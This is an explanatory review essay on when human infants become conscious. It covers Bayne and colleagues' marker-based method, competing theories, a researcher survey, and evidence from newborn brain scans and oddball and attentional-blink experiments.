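# "Consciousness in the cradle": when infants become conscious, and what the case teaches about other minds

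## The question, the range of answers and the paper's method

Research on infant consciousness concerns when subjective experience begins in human development and what form it first takes. Estimates range from the second trimester of pregnancy to about the age of four. *Consciousness in the cradle* (2023), a review article by Tim Bayne, Joel Frohlich, Rhodri Cusack, Julia Moser and Lorina Naci in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, defends a date towards the early end of that range. Much of the article is about method, because babies cannot say what they experience. Researchers who study animals or unresponsive patients face the same problem.

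### What consciousness means here, and why infants are a hard case

*Consciousness in the cradle* uses "consciousness" to mean subjective experience. Frohlich and Bayne (2024), in *Markers of consciousness in infants*, adopt the philosopher Thomas Nagel's definition: an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. If it feels like something to be a newborn, the newborn is conscious, even if it has no idea of itself and cannot reflect on what it feels. Some doubts about whether newborns are conscious come from confusing experience with self-awareness. Frohlich, in *When does the first spark of human consciousness ignite?*, gives the example of adults absorbed in music or exercise, who can lose their sense of self and still have experiences.

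Researchers usually find out whether adults are conscious by asking them. Infants cannot answer, follow an instruction or control their limbs well enough to signal, and almost no adult remembers infancy. Even monkeys are easier to study in one respect, because experimenters can train them to touch an image they see and to press a key when they see none, but cannot train newborns to do either (Passos-Ferreira, 2023, *Are Infants Conscious?*).

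Babies' behaviour is weaker evidence of consciousness than one might expect, because the brain does a great deal without awareness. People with blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the primary visual cortex, deny seeing an object in the affected part of their visual field but can still point to it fairly accurately. A two-month-old who smiles at her mother may be recognising her consciously or smiling automatically, and Passos-Ferreira argues that observation alone cannot settle which. It is just as easy to overlook consciousness that is present. Some adults with severe brain injuries show no outward response but turn out to have a rich inner life they cannot express, and Frohlich and Bayne think immature movement could hide an infant's experience in a similar way.

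Mistakes about infant consciousness have harmed infants. Into the 1980s, surgeons commonly operated on infants with little or no anaesthesia. Jeffrey Lawson, born prematurely in February 1985, was awake during heart surgery, with only a muscle relaxant to keep him still, and died five weeks later. According to Scientific American's *When does consciousness emerge in babies?*, the anaesthesiologist tried to reassure his mother by saying there was no evidence that premature babies felt pain. General anaesthesia carried a risk of breathing problems in infants, but many clinicians also believed that newborns' nervous systems were too immature for them to feel pain, and took their defensive reactions to be reflexes.

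Surgical practice has changed since, but around 2000 newborns in intensive care still routinely went through procedures such as intubation without pain relief. Frohlich and Bayne concede that their method offers no easy way to address pain directly, because nobody has a well-confirmed way to distinguish felt pain in a young infant from nociception, the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli. They ask the more basic question of whether the infant has any experience at all.

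### Early-onset and late-onset views

On late-onset views, consciousness depends on cognitive capacities that a child probably lacks until at least its first birthday. On early-onset views, consciousness is probably present at birth or shortly after, and may arise as early as the third trimester.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds a view that implies one of the latest starting points for consciousness. He argues that a creature has conscious experience only if it can grasp the difference between how things are and how they seem. Young children fail tests of that distinction. In one test, an experimenter shows a child a sponge that looks like a rock and lets the child handle it. When asked afterwards what the object looks like, children under about four answer "sponge". The psychologists Perner and Dienes (2002), in *Developmental aspects of consciousness*, read Carruthers from this evidence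 as denying consciousness before about four. Bayne, in an essay for Big Think, gives the age as three.

Perner and Dienes settle on 12 to 15 months, give or take three months, using five approaches. In three of them, they look for abilities that adults seem unable to exercise without awareness: using words to refer to objects, controlling their own actions and attention, and explicitly remembering past events. They test memory through delayed imitation. An experimenter touches a box with his forehead and the box lights up. When given the box a day later, many infants of around 14 months copy the gesture. In a related test, adults with amnesia repeated demonstrated actions no more often than people who had never seen them, which suggests that the copying draws on explicit memory. In the other two approaches, Perner and Dienes start from the theory that a mental state is conscious only if the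 person can have a thought about it. They then look for the first signs that children understand their own mental states, such as talking about what they want or know.

The five routes do not support a late date equally. If delayed imitation needs consciousness, then an infant who manages it at 14 months is conscious at 14 months, but this doesn't show whether the same infant was conscious at two months. The routes through language, control and memory can therefore show only that consciousness has arrived by a certain age. To rule it out before that age, we need a claim about what consciousness requires, and only the higher-order theory provides one. Perner and Dienes acknowledge that even this theory gives little support for a late date. Infants may be able to think about their own states well before they can talk about them, so consciousness "might be much earlier", and nobody knows which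 preverbal measure would reveal it.

### What four theories imply

Bayne and colleagues consider four influential theories and find that few theories of consciousness make clear predictions about its beginning.

Higher-order theories, including Carruthers's, hold that a perception becomes conscious when the mind represents that perception. Traditional versions require concepts for this representation, which implies that consciousness begins late. More recent versions require only that the brain model how reliable its own perceptual signals are, which takes no concepts, so consciousness could come long before conceptual thought. Some defenders of the traditional versions also dispute the late date. Passos-Ferreira cites Rocco Gennaro, who credits infants with primitive mental concepts within the first year. Carruthers keeps the late date and explains away the intuition against it. He thinks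 adults who picture a baby's experience imagine it as conscious, then mistake a feature of their own imagining for a fact about the baby.

Local re-entry theory, also called recurrent processing theory, ties visual experience to signals that loop back within the visual cortex. Anatomical evidence suggests that an infant's visual system cannot support such loops before about seven months, and younger infants also don't show masking, in which one image makes another invisible. On this theory, conscious vision therefore seems to begin late, but a younger baby might still consciously hear or feel touch.

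Integrated information theory, by contrast, suggests an early onset. It identifies consciousness with the information that a system holds as a whole beyond what its parts hold. Nobody can measure the theory's exact quantity, Max-Φ, in a brain, but researchers have measured an approximation, and their results imply that consciousness is present near birth.

Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for many mental processes to use. Some workspace linking the parietal and prefrontal regions seems to exist from birth. It is uncertain whether this is enough for consciousness, partly because the theory's advocates have not specified how wide a broadcast must be to count as global. Reviewers therefore disagree about how to classify the theory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists it among the early-onset theories, while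 Passos-Ferreira found it unclear what the theory implies about infants.

All four theories give an important role to the thalamus and cortex working together. If consciousness requires this, it cannot begin before about 24 to 26 weeks of gestation, when the connections between the two form. The theories otherwise agree on little, so a researcher who started from one of them would largely settle the date by choosing that theory and, within the higher-order family, by choosing a version of it. Because the science of consciousness has not converged on a single theory, Bayne and colleagues decline to start from any. In her 2023 article, Passos-Ferreira instead weighs theories alongside evidence from behaviour and the brain, and she also concludes that newborns are conscious.

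### The cluster-based approach

Bayne and colleagues propose starting instead from markers, which are measurable brain responses or behaviours that go with consciousness in adults. Researchers first establish a marker in people who can report their experience, such as a brain response that appears when volunteers say they saw an image but not when they say they saw nothing. Passos-Ferreira (2024), in *Can we detect consciousness in newborn infants?*, notes that scientists already apply markers of this kind to animals and to patients who cannot speak. Researchers then find the youngest age at which infants show each marker. If several markers that rest on different methods and different aspects of mental life first appear at about the same age, Bayne and colleagues infer that consciousness is present at that age. They do not treat any single marker as proof, but they say agreement among many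 could justify moving from agnosticism to belief.

The method still depends partly on theory, since particular theories inspired some of the markers. Frohlich and Bayne reply that a sufficiently varied collection of markers will not favour any one theory.

How much a marker can show about consciousness depends on its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is how often the marker is present when consciousness is present, and specificity is how often it is absent when consciousness is absent. A two-way marker has high sensitivity and specificity, so its presence indicates consciousness and its absence indicates the lack of it. A one-way marker has high specificity but low or unknown sensitivity. Spoken report is a one-way marker, since someone who describes what she sees is almost certainly conscious, but a silent person may be conscious too.

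Some invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose a brain response occurs in 30 per cent of conscious people and 5 per cent of unconscious people, and that the chance that a given person is conscious is 50 per cent before the test. Finding the response raises that chance to about 86 per cent, but failing to find it lowers the chance only to about 42 per cent. If the response instead occurred in 95 per cent of conscious people, failing to find it would lower the chance to 5 per cent.

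Bayne and colleagues work mainly with one-way markers. If such a marker first appears at five months, that is evidence that consciousness has begun by then, but its absence at four months is almost no evidence that consciousness had yet to begin. The markers can therefore set only the latest date for the start of consciousness, and finding new markers in younger infants can only move that date earlier. For the earliest possible date, Bayne and colleagues rely on the anatomy of the thalamus and cortex. The calculation above also assumes that a marker is as specific in babies as in adults. Frohlich and Bayne would not assume that of any one marker, which is why they want several.

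"Consciousness in the cradle" puts more weight on brain responses than on behaviour. The behaviours that indicate consciousness most reliably, such as deliberate action, are mostly beyond young infants, and those they do have, such as looking and crying, can be interpreted in several ways. Estimates based on behaviour also tend to move to younger ages as psychologists devise better tasks. Perner and Dienes cite a 1985 study that found delayed imitation at 14 months and a 1988 study that found some evidence of it at nine. They also cite one researcher whose estimates for planning a new sequence of actions went from about 12 months in 1989 to perhaps eight in 1999. If consciousness comes before the muscle control needed to express it, behaviour alone will always give too late a date.

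Three recording techniques supply most of the brain evidence:

- Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up the brain's electrical activity through a net of electrodes on the scalp, which an infant can wear in a caregiver's arms.
- Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the faint magnetic fields that brain activity produces, and some systems can record a fetus through the mother's abdomen.
- Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of activity and locates them to within a centimetre, usually while the infant sleeps, because the scanner is loud and movement spoils the images.

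The article brings together four lines of evidence: networks of brain regions that are active together at rest, attention, the combining of information from different senses, and the brain's response to unexpected sounds. It concludes that recent research "points in favor of early-onset accounts".

That wording leaves the exact date open, and readers have interpreted it differently. Trinity College Dublin's *New research sheds fresh light on mystery of infant consciousness* (2023), the announcement from Cusack and Naci's university, refers to conscious experience "by birth, and perhaps even in late pregnancy". The letter *Cluster Kinds and the Developmental Origins of Consciousness*, which welcomes the method but raises complications, takes the paper to say that consciousness emerges in the last trimester. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists the article under views that date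 the onset to the first six months after birth. In 2024 Frohlich and Bayne themselves wrote that consciousness is likely to be in place by five months "if not earlier". Such disagreement is to be expected when a method gives a latest date for onset, and five months is the more cautious statement of what the method had shown.

### What researchers in the field believe

Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026), in *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, surveyed people attending two conferences in 2025, one on infant consciousness at New York University and the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness in Crete. They defined consciousness as Bayne and colleagues do. Of the 247 respondents, 75 per cent said that newborns are typically conscious, 9 per cent said they are not, and 16 per cent were agnostic. The largest group dated the onset to late pregnancy.

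| When consciousness first develops | All (247) | Neuroscientists (77) | Philosophers (72) | Have written about infants (55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 24 weeks of gestation | 13% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| Later in pregnancy | 44% | 38% | 53% | 45% |
| At birth | 10% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| In the first six months | 13% | 14% | 8% | 18% |
| After six months | 6% | 9% | 6% | 5% |
| Agnostic or other | 14% | 14% | 17% | 7% |

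For self-consciousness, however, 49 per cent placed the onset after six months. Asked for the best guide to infant consciousness, with more than one answer allowed, 60 per cent named behavioural markers, 59 per cent neural markers and only 30 per cent theories. Global workspace was the most popular theory, at 39 per cent, again with several choices allowed. Most respondents thus share the authors' reluctance to settle the question by theory, but not their preference for neural over behavioural evidence.

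The sample is narrow: about a fifth of those registered for the conferences replied, mostly Western academics who chose to take part, and clinicians and the general public were barely represented. The survey left terms such as "self-consciousness" and "marker" undefined. The programme of NYU's *Infant Consciousness Conference* lists Bayne as a keynote speaker and Frohlich as a symposium speaker, so some respondents may have come because they already found the case for early onset interesting. That probably did not distort the result much. At the Crete meeting, 72 per cent of respondents said that newborns are conscious, compared with 81 per cent in New York, and the difference was not statistically significant.

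Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers use their figures to correct the 2023 article. Bayne and colleagues had described answers ranging from 24 to 26 weeks of gestation to around the first birthday, which could suggest that the two ends are equally serious candidates. Among these respondents, late pregnancy had about seven times the support of any date after six months, and 13 per cent chose a date before 24 weeks, which is outside the article's range. The survey's last category, which begins at six months, drew 6 per cent, so support for what the article calls late onset, around the first birthday or later, can be no higher than that.

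The majority view that the article supports predates it. In 2018–19, 80 per cent of respondents from the same association said that babies are conscious, and in a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, 83 per cent said that newborns are.

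## Evidence from brain anatomy and resting activity

### The earliest possible date

The thalamus relays signals from the eyes, ears and skin to the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Until thalamocortical connections form, those signals have no established route to the cortex. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni, 2025) estimates that these connections form at around week 25 of gestation, and *Not with a "zap" but with a "beep"* (Frohlich, Bayne and colleagues, 2023) puts it at 26 weeks.

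Besides the agreement among theories, Frohlich and Bayne cite the effects of spinal anaesthesia as a reason for treating these connections as necessary. It blocks signals from the body to the brain, and young infants under it fall into a sleep-like state, with the slow waves and short bursts of rhythmic activity that mark sleep in an EEG. Frohlich and Bayne infer that a young brain needs sensory input to stay conscious. A second-trimester fetus has an even less mature brain and no such input to its cortex, so they think it could hardly be conscious. The argument depends on the sleep-like state being unconscious, and it has little force against anyone who thinks consciousness does not need the cortex.

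Frohlich and Bayne regard consciousness between the formation of these connections and birth as a possibility that "remains speculative".

### Accounts that do not start from the cortex

Bayne and colleagues' lower limit depends on the thalamocortical system being necessary for consciousness, which they write in *Consciousness in the cradle* is "widely, although not universally" accepted. Some of the dissent comes from the study of animals. Birds, for example, can do many of the same cognitive tasks as mammals without a neocortex, the layered cortex that mammals have. According to Cabral-Calderin and colleagues, Feinberg and Mallatt think a vertebrate needs a forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain for sensory consciousness, but not a developed cerebral cortex. They consider the optic tectum, a midbrain structure that combines information from several senses, the centre of consciousness in fish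 and amphibians. The simplest living vertebrate that meets their conditions is the lamprey, a jawless fish.

Feinberg and Mallatt hold that a midbrain can support experience in a lamprey. Their account does not imply that it can in a human fetus before 24 weeks, because they also hold that the centre of consciousness moved to the cortex as mammals evolved. Arguing for an earlier human date from their work requires the further assumption that the mammalian midbrain kept its old capacity.

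Subcortical views of infant consciousness have sizeable support. In their conference survey, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers asked for the main neural basis of infant consciousness and allowed several answers. Forty-two per cent of respondents chose sensory cortex, 28 per cent subcortical systems and 22 per cent frontal cortex, while 42 per cent were agnostic or gave another answer. Only 13 per cent dated consciousness to before 24 weeks, so at least half of those who chose subcortical systems did not date it that early. Some of them may have been thinking of the thalamus, which is also subcortical.

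*The forgotten body* (2024), a letter in the journal that published the original article, makes the broader objection that Bayne and colleagues tacitly assume activity in the cortex is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness, and that they ask when consciousness begins but not how. Cabral-Calderin and colleagues also emphasise the body. They point out that a fetus relies on touch, movement and hearing well before it has much use for vision, and suggest that life in the womb may be crucial to how people first experience themselves and the world.

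The charge is only partly fair. Bayne and colleagues state their assumption that consciousness requires the thalamocortical system, which readers may reject, and they infer consciousness from specific markers, not merely from an active cortex. But their brain markers all come from cortical networks and responses, so their method would miss any experience that did not involve the cortex. If such experience exists, their earliest date is too late. Their latest date would still hold, because a marker that indicates consciousness at birth does so even if consciousness began earlier without the cortex.

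### The default mode network in adults

The first of the article's four lines of evidence comes from brain networks that are active at rest. When an adult lies in a scanner with nothing to do, activity rises and falls together in a set of regions called the default mode network. It includes the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain. Researchers associate this network with mind-wandering and thoughts about oneself. Two other networks link frontal and parietal regions. The dorsal attention network directs attention to the outside world, and the executive control network helps plan and monitor behaviour.

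In adults, the default mode network tends to be quiet when the frontoparietal networks are active, and vice versa. Hu, Cusack and Naci (2022), in *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness*, review evidence that this alternation disappears under deep anaesthesia, whichever drug produces it, and after severe brain injuries that abolish awareness. It is missing even in patients in a vegetative state who are awake with their eyes open but show no awareness, so it seems to be linked to awareness and not simply to being awake. The alternation returns when patients recover consciousness. Consciousness can probably occur without default mode activity, which is why Bayne and colleagues look at the relation between the networks as well as at the default mode network itself.

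### What scans of newborns have shown

Early infant studies found little of this. In 2007 Fransson and colleagues saw only separate front and back fragments of the default mode network in preterm infants. In 2009 Gao and colleagues found the network's two main hubs in two-week-olds, but not its parietal, temporal and hippocampal parts, and called it "primitive and incomplete". A 2011 study found that the best-connected regions of the infant brain lay almost entirely in sensory and motor areas. In 2013 Gao's group studied 51 full-term newborns and reported that the alternation between the default mode and dorsal attention networks was absent at birth and apparent at one year.

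Hu and colleagues thought that small samples and weak scanners explained much of the disagreement. They used the Developing Human Connectome Project, a public collection of scans of newborns from a London hospital. Each scan lasted 15 minutes and recorded the whole brain about every 0.4 seconds. After excluding infants who moved too much, the researchers had 282 scans of full-term babies and 146 of babies born preterm. Half of the preterm scans were taken before term age, on average about 35 weeks after the mother's last period, and half at term age, at about 41 weeks. The 428 scans came from about 390 babies, because 37 preterm infants were scanned at both ages. *Consciousness in the cradle* gives the number of scans as the number of newborns. A group of 176 adults served as a reference.

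The researchers marked 19 regions that make up the three networks in adults and measured how closely activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together. If a network exists as a unit, its regions should correlate more strongly with each other than with regions in the other networks. This was true of all three networks in full-term newborns. The default mode and dorsal attention networks were also the least correlated pair, as in adults, and Hu and colleagues interpret this as the beginning of the alternation seen in adults.

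Preterm babies at term age showed a weaker form of the same pattern. Their default mode and dorsal attention networks were less cohesive than those of full-term babies, and their dorsal attention and executive networks were less distinct from each other. Before term age, only the dorsal attention network formed a distinct unit, and the default mode and dorsal attention networks were not yet the least correlated pair. In the 37 infants scanned twice, the correlation between those two networks fell as the infants approached term. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on age since conception than on whether the baby spends the last weeks inside or outside the womb. Few of the babies were born before 28 weeks, so the result may not apply to infants that premature.

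The finding is less striking than it sounds, for two reasons. First, "reciprocal" here means that the networks are less correlated with each other than other networks are, which is a weaker condition than one becoming inactive as the other becomes active. This may partly explain why Gao's group, who looked for opposed activity, did not find it at birth. Second, Hu and colleagues began with a map of adult networks. When they had a computer group the 19 regions by similarity, the adult regions fell neatly into three networks, but the newborns' regions came out mixed together. Eyre and colleagues searched the same project's data in 2021 without a fixed adult map and found several adult-like networks but no default mode network. Hu and colleagues reply that the results of such searches depend on how many networks the researcher tells the software to look for, and that a different setting might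 have kept the default mode network whole.

Other studies suggest that newborns have a rough version of the default mode network, which changes quickly. Frohlich and Bayne cite a 2023 study that found default mode, frontoparietal and dorsal attention connectivity at birth, and a 2015 study that found synchronised default mode activity in fetuses at 37 weeks. Derman and Ferradal (2025), in *Tracking functional brain networks in preterm and term infants using precision mapping*, mapped networks in individual babies and found that the default mode network matured fastest after birth.

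Hu and colleagues conclude that the circuitry for conscious awareness is present by term age and not before. The "not before" is justified only if the absence of the network pattern in an infant indicates a lack of consciousness. Bayne and colleagues treat only the pattern's presence as informative, so on their view a baby of 35 weeks who lacks it might still be conscious.

### Small-world organisation and other recent findings

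Naci's group has since examined how efficiently the whole newborn brain is connected. A network has small-world organisation if its members form tight local clusters and a few long-range links keep the route between any two members short. In a brain, the clusters would allow specialised processing and the long links would let the brain combine the results. In adults, this organisation changes during sleep, under anaesthesia and after brain injury.

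Hu, Coppola and colleagues (2025), in *Typical and disrupted small-world architecture and regional communication*, scored each brain by comparing it with two artificial networks of the same size. A regular lattice has high clustering but long routes, and a random network has short routes but little clustering. The score is

φ = 1 − √((ΔC² + ΔL²) / 2)

where ΔC measures how far clustering falls short of the lattice's, and ΔL how far routes exceed those of the random network. Both run from 0 to 1, so a brain with the lattice's clustering and the random network's short routes would score 1. If ΔC were 0.4 and ΔL 0.2, to take invented values, the score would be about 0.68. The researchers counted 0.6 or more as small-world organisation.

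| Group | Networks that formed distinct units (2022) | Default mode and dorsal attention the least correlated pair (2022) | Share with small-world organisation (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | All three | Yes | 100% |
| Full-term newborns | All three | Yes | 97.8% |
| Preterm infants at term age | All three | Yes | 90.3% |
| Preterm infants before term age | Dorsal attention only | No | 72.9% |

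The later study used 278 scans of full-term infants, 72 of preterm infants at term age and 70 of preterm infants before term age. These come from the same data release as the 2022 scans, so the studies' agreement is not independent confirmation. Their results also suggest different dates. The network pattern seems to appear at about term, but nearly three quarters of the preterm infants already had small-world organisation about five weeks earlier. Hu and colleagues still call this youngest group dramatically underdeveloped, because its average scores were lower and 32 per cent of its brain regions communicated less efficiently than in full-term babies. By term age, only 3 of 217 regions still lagged.

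The lag before term was greatest in the regions that control the mouth and hands. All of the mouth regions were less efficient, as were 57 per cent of the hand regions and 19 per cent of the regions in the visual network. Hu and colleagues connect this with the fetus's movements in the womb and with the idea that early awareness is awareness of the body. The finding fits the emphasis of *The forgotten body*, but it concerns how the cortex represents the body, so it does not count against a cortical account.

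Other researchers agree more on whether newborns have small-world organisation than on how prematurity alters it. According to *Functional brain connectivity from the fetal period through infancy*, a 2026 review, very preterm babies still have small-world organisation at term age. One comparison of 66 very preterm and 66 term-born infants found less clustering and longer paths through the network in the preterm group, but another, of 24 preterm and 51 term-born infants, found stronger small-world organisation in the preterm group.

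The same London project also provides evidence on pain. *Differential maturation of the brain networks* (2025) examined connections among 12 pain-related regions in 372 newborns aged 26 to 42 weeks. Older babies had more of these connections, and age explained about half of the variation. Neuroscience News' *Pain Perception in Babies Develops in Stages After Birth* reports that the network for sensing pain matures at around 34 to 36 weeks, the one for its emotional side at 36 to 38 weeks, and the one for evaluating it after 42 weeks. These ages describe connections at rest, so they do not establish when a baby first feels pain.

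### Sleep and the capacity for consciousness

The newborns in the network studies were probably asleep for most or all of the scan, as is usual in infant scanning. *Developmental Trajectories and Differences in Functional Brain Network Properties* (López-Guerrero and Alcauter, 2025), which uses the same London data, describes resting-state research on "naturally sleeping babies". Hu, Cusack and Naci therefore ask whether newborns have the capacity for conscious experience, and do not say that the babies were having experiences in the scanner.

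This complicates the comparison with adults. Anaesthetised adults keep the capacity for consciousness but lose the alternation between networks until the drug wears off, so in adults the alternation goes with being conscious at the time. If a sleeping newborn shows it, either the newborn is having some experience in its sleep or the pattern means something different in infants. The first is conceivable because newborns spend time in active sleep, which resembles the phase in which adults dream most vividly, but Frohlich and Bayne caution that the rapid eye movements of active sleep are not sufficient evidence of dreaming. If the pattern does mean something different in infants, the scans still show that much of the wiring adults use is in place, which makes consciousness at birth more plausible but does not demonstrate it. Some groups can now scan awake infants, and comparing the same babies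 awake, in active sleep and in quiet sleep would help to decide between the two explanations.

### The complexity of brain responses

A measure of whether an infant is conscious at a given moment would avoid this problem. The best candidate in adults is the perturbational complexity index. A researcher uses a magnetic coil held to the head to briefly stimulate a patch of cortex, while EEG electrodes record where and when the rest of the brain responds. A computer then compresses the record. The score is low if the response stays local or spreads as one uniform wave, because such a record compresses well, and high if many regions respond in different ways. Frohlich and Bayne call the index extremely accurate in adults across wakefulness, sleep, anaesthesia and disorders of consciousness. It comes close to being a two-way marker, so if it worked equally well in infants, a low score would be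 evidence that a baby was not conscious, which the network findings cannot provide.

Frohlich and Bayne consider it unethical to use magnetic pulses on very young, developing brains. Frohlich and colleagues therefore proposed a sensory version in 2023, which replaces the pulse with a stimulus such as a sound. Frohlich and Bayne suggest that smells could also work, with the baby's sniffing as a behavioural response to compare with the brain's. A magnetic pulse acts on the cortex directly, but a sound has to pass through the ear and the auditory pathway, so a low score might reflect immature hearing. Frohlich and Bayne wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet properly implemented the sensory index around birth with recordings from many sensors.

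Existing related measurements conflict. The complexity of spontaneous brain activity is generally higher in active sleep than in quiet sleep and rises gradually around birth, which would fit a gradual emergence of consciousness soon after birth. But when Frohlich, Moser and colleagues measured the brain's magnetic responses to sounds in fetuses and newborns, complexity fell as birth approached. *Complexity of brain activity found to decrease with fetal maturation* (Medical Xpress, 2024) reports that the decline continued after birth and was faster in males than in females. The result surprised the researchers, who suggest that a maturing brain moves from disorder to more ordered patterns of connection.

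The decline is not evidence that a fetus becomes less conscious as its brain matures, because the measurement used a single signal from each recording, whereas the adult index depends on how responses differ across the brain. Random noise in one signal also raises the score because it is hard to compress, so the decline may mean only that the response to sound has become less noisy.

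## Evidence from experiments with sounds and images

The other three lines of evidence in *Consciousness in the cradle* come from experiments in which researchers play sounds or show images and record how the infant responds. Most of these experiments test babies who are awake, so they avoid the main difficulty with the network scans.

### The local–global oddball test

A listener hears four tones, low-low-low-high, repeated many times with a pause between repetitions. The last tone always differs from the three before it, but it soon becomes predictable. If the sequence then changes to low-low-low-low, all four tones are the same, but the sequence surprises anyone who has learned the pattern. The BBC Science Focus article *We may have to rethink consciousness completely. Here's why* uses the same example, and in it Frohlich calls noticing the change a sign of working memory and possibly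 of consciousness.

Experimenters also reverse the rule, so that each sequence is sometimes expected and sometimes surprising.

| Sequence | When low-low-low-high is the rule | When low-low-low-low is the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low-low-low-high | Odd tone, expected sequence | Odd tone, odd sequence |
| Low-low-low-low | No odd tone, odd sequence | No odd tone, expected sequence |

About 100 milliseconds after an odd tone, an adult's brain produces a mismatch response, even if the person is ignoring the sounds, asleep or in a coma. A second response, the P300, follows at about 300 milliseconds. A P300 to an odd tone is weak evidence of consciousness, because comatose patients can produce one. Passos-Ferreira reports that the P300 to an odd sequence is absent in comatose patients and in sleeping or inattentive adults, so it is more informative. To detect an odd sequence, the listener has to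 remember the pattern across several repetitions, and adults seem to need awareness for that.

Even if the response to an odd sequence is a sign of consciousness, its absence does not show that someone is unconscious, because an awake person who is thinking about something else may not produce it. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) cites recordings in which the response disappeared in all sleep, including the phase of vivid dreaming.

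An infant's detection of odd sound sequences is stronger evidence about consciousness than a failure to detect them, but researchers dispute how strong. Passos-Ferreira writes that nobody has observed unconscious detection of such sequences in other subjects. However, Tzovara and colleagues reported in 2015 that some comatose patients did detect them. Critics replied that those patients' brains might have been tracking simpler statistics of the sounds. Infants' brains might be doing the same.

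### Three-month-olds

Basirat, Dehaene and Dehaene-Lambertz (2014), in *A hierarchy of cortical responses to sequence violations in three-month-old infants*, adapted the test for 29 infants aged 11 to 15 weeks. They replaced the tones with the vowels "a" and "i", spoken by faces on a screen, because babies that age like to watch people talk. The first 15 sequences in each block taught the rule. Of the next 60, 45 followed it and 15 broke it. The infants wore nets of 128 electrodes. The researchers tested another 20 infants but excluded them, mostly because they fussed, moved too much or gave too little usable data.

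An odd vowel produced an early response at around 300 milliseconds. An odd sequence also produced a slow wave over the front of the head, which was statistically significant from 884 to 1,140 milliseconds. The most telling comparison used sequences of four identical vowels, which produced a larger slow wave when they broke the rule than when they followed it (p < 0.01). Because the vowel did not change within these sequences, a simple reaction to change cannot explain the difference.

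A more complicated reaction to rare sounds might explain the late wave. The repeated vowel made up about 94 per cent of the test sounds in blocks where four identical vowels were the rule, but only 81 per cent in the other blocks. Basirat and colleagues think differences like this can explain why the rule influenced even the early response. They attribute the late wave to a separate system that learns whole sequences, but the design does not fully rule out the imbalance as a cause of that wave too.

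The infant wave also differs from the adult P300. It takes about three times as long to appear and is a negative voltage at the front of the scalp, while the adult response is positive and central. Basirat and colleagues equate the two because they occur under similar conditions. They cite a 2002 study by Friederici and colleagues in which infants produced the slow wave after an odd sound only when they were awake.

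### Newborns and fetuses

Moser and colleagues (2020) gave 20 newborns a version of the test and recorded their brain responses with MEG. The babies responded to odd tones, but they responded to odd sequences only if their heart rate varied a lot, which the researchers took as a sign of alertness. This is the strongest evidence from sound for consciousness near birth, because the response depended on alertness as it does in adults. But dividing 20 babies by alertness leaves small groups, so the result needs repeating in a larger sample.

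In 2021 Moser's group tested 56 fetuses in the same way and found a late response to odd sequences from about 35 weeks of gestation. Passos-Ferreira argues that anyone who accepts the newborn result as evidence of consciousness should also accept the fetal result.

Dehaene-Lambertz, one of Basirat's co-authors, has an objection that applies only to the fetuses. As Frohlich and Bayne report it, the fetuses responded to odd sequences but not to odd tones, the reverse of what one would expect from an immature listener. They may have heard each set of tones as a single sound, much as an adult hears a doorbell chime. Low-low-low-low would then be one odd sound among many identical ones, which a sleeping or comatose brain can detect. The newborns responded to odd tones within the sequences, so they evidently heard the tones separately.

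Passos-Ferreira notes that the chemical environment of the womb sedates the fetus, so even a fetus with a mature enough brain may not be conscious.

An experiment with newborns shows why the timing of a brain wave is not enough to establish awareness. In *Evidence for temporal-coherence-based segregation of complex auditory scenes*, Polver, Kovács and colleagues (2026) played newborns patterns of sound hidden in random noise. The components of each pattern changed together, which helps adults hear them as one object against a background. Compared with noise alone, the patterns produced an early response at 300 to 600 and another at 600 to 1,000 milliseconds, strongest towards the front and centre of the head. The babies were a few days old and in deep sleep, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *newborns detect sound patterns while asleep*.

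A late wave near the front of the head can therefore occur without consciousness, unless newborns have experiences in deep sleep. That doesn't undermine the local–global results, because the babies in this experiment had no rule to learn across sequences. But the case for consciousness must then rest on what triggers the late response and on whether the infant must be alert to produce it.

### Attention and the attentional blink

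Attention is an uncertain marker of consciousness. People are usually conscious of what they attend to, but a sudden movement or flash can draw attention automatically, and studies of blindsight suggest that this can happen without awareness. Newborns have this automatic kind of attention. By three months it engages frontal and parietal networks, as in adults, but Frohlich and Bayne do not treat it as sufficient evidence of consciousness.

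"Consciousness in the cradle" gives more weight to attention that infants direct themselves, which appears at around four months. In one task, a cue flashes on one side of a screen and an attractive display then appears elsewhere. Four-month-olds who have learned this pattern can resist looking at the cue.

Frohlich and Bayne regard the attentional blink as even better evidence. When adults watch for two targets in quick succession, they often miss the second if it comes 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first. The image of the second target reaches the brain, but the first is still occupying their attention. In adults this happens only if they consciously saw the first target, so the same effect in infants would suggest that they too had consciously seen the first target.

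Hochmann and Kouider (2022) tested for an attentional blink by showing infants faces and tracking where they looked. At five months, seeing one face could prevent infants from noticing another that appeared up to 1,200 milliseconds later. The same procedure produces a blink of about 200 milliseconds in adults and three-year-olds. Passos-Ferreira also describes a study by Leroy and colleagues in which three-month-olds saw a teddy bear followed by a face. While the infants processed the first image, they showed a late brain response and their pupils widened.

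If infants have a slower form of the adult bottleneck, we would expect this long delay, which also roughly matches the timing of their late brain waves. But Passos-Ferreira mentions that one image might interfere with another without either being conscious, and that some researchers question whether infants under six months have a true attentional blink.

### A late wave after a briefly shown face

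Kouider and colleagues (2013) looked for a brain response that marks when an image becomes visible. They showed faces to 80 children aged 5, 12 and 15 months, varying how long each face appeared between masking images. In adults, early brain responses grow gradually with longer exposures, but a later response, about 300 milliseconds after the image appears, rises sharply once the image lasts long enough for people to say they saw it.

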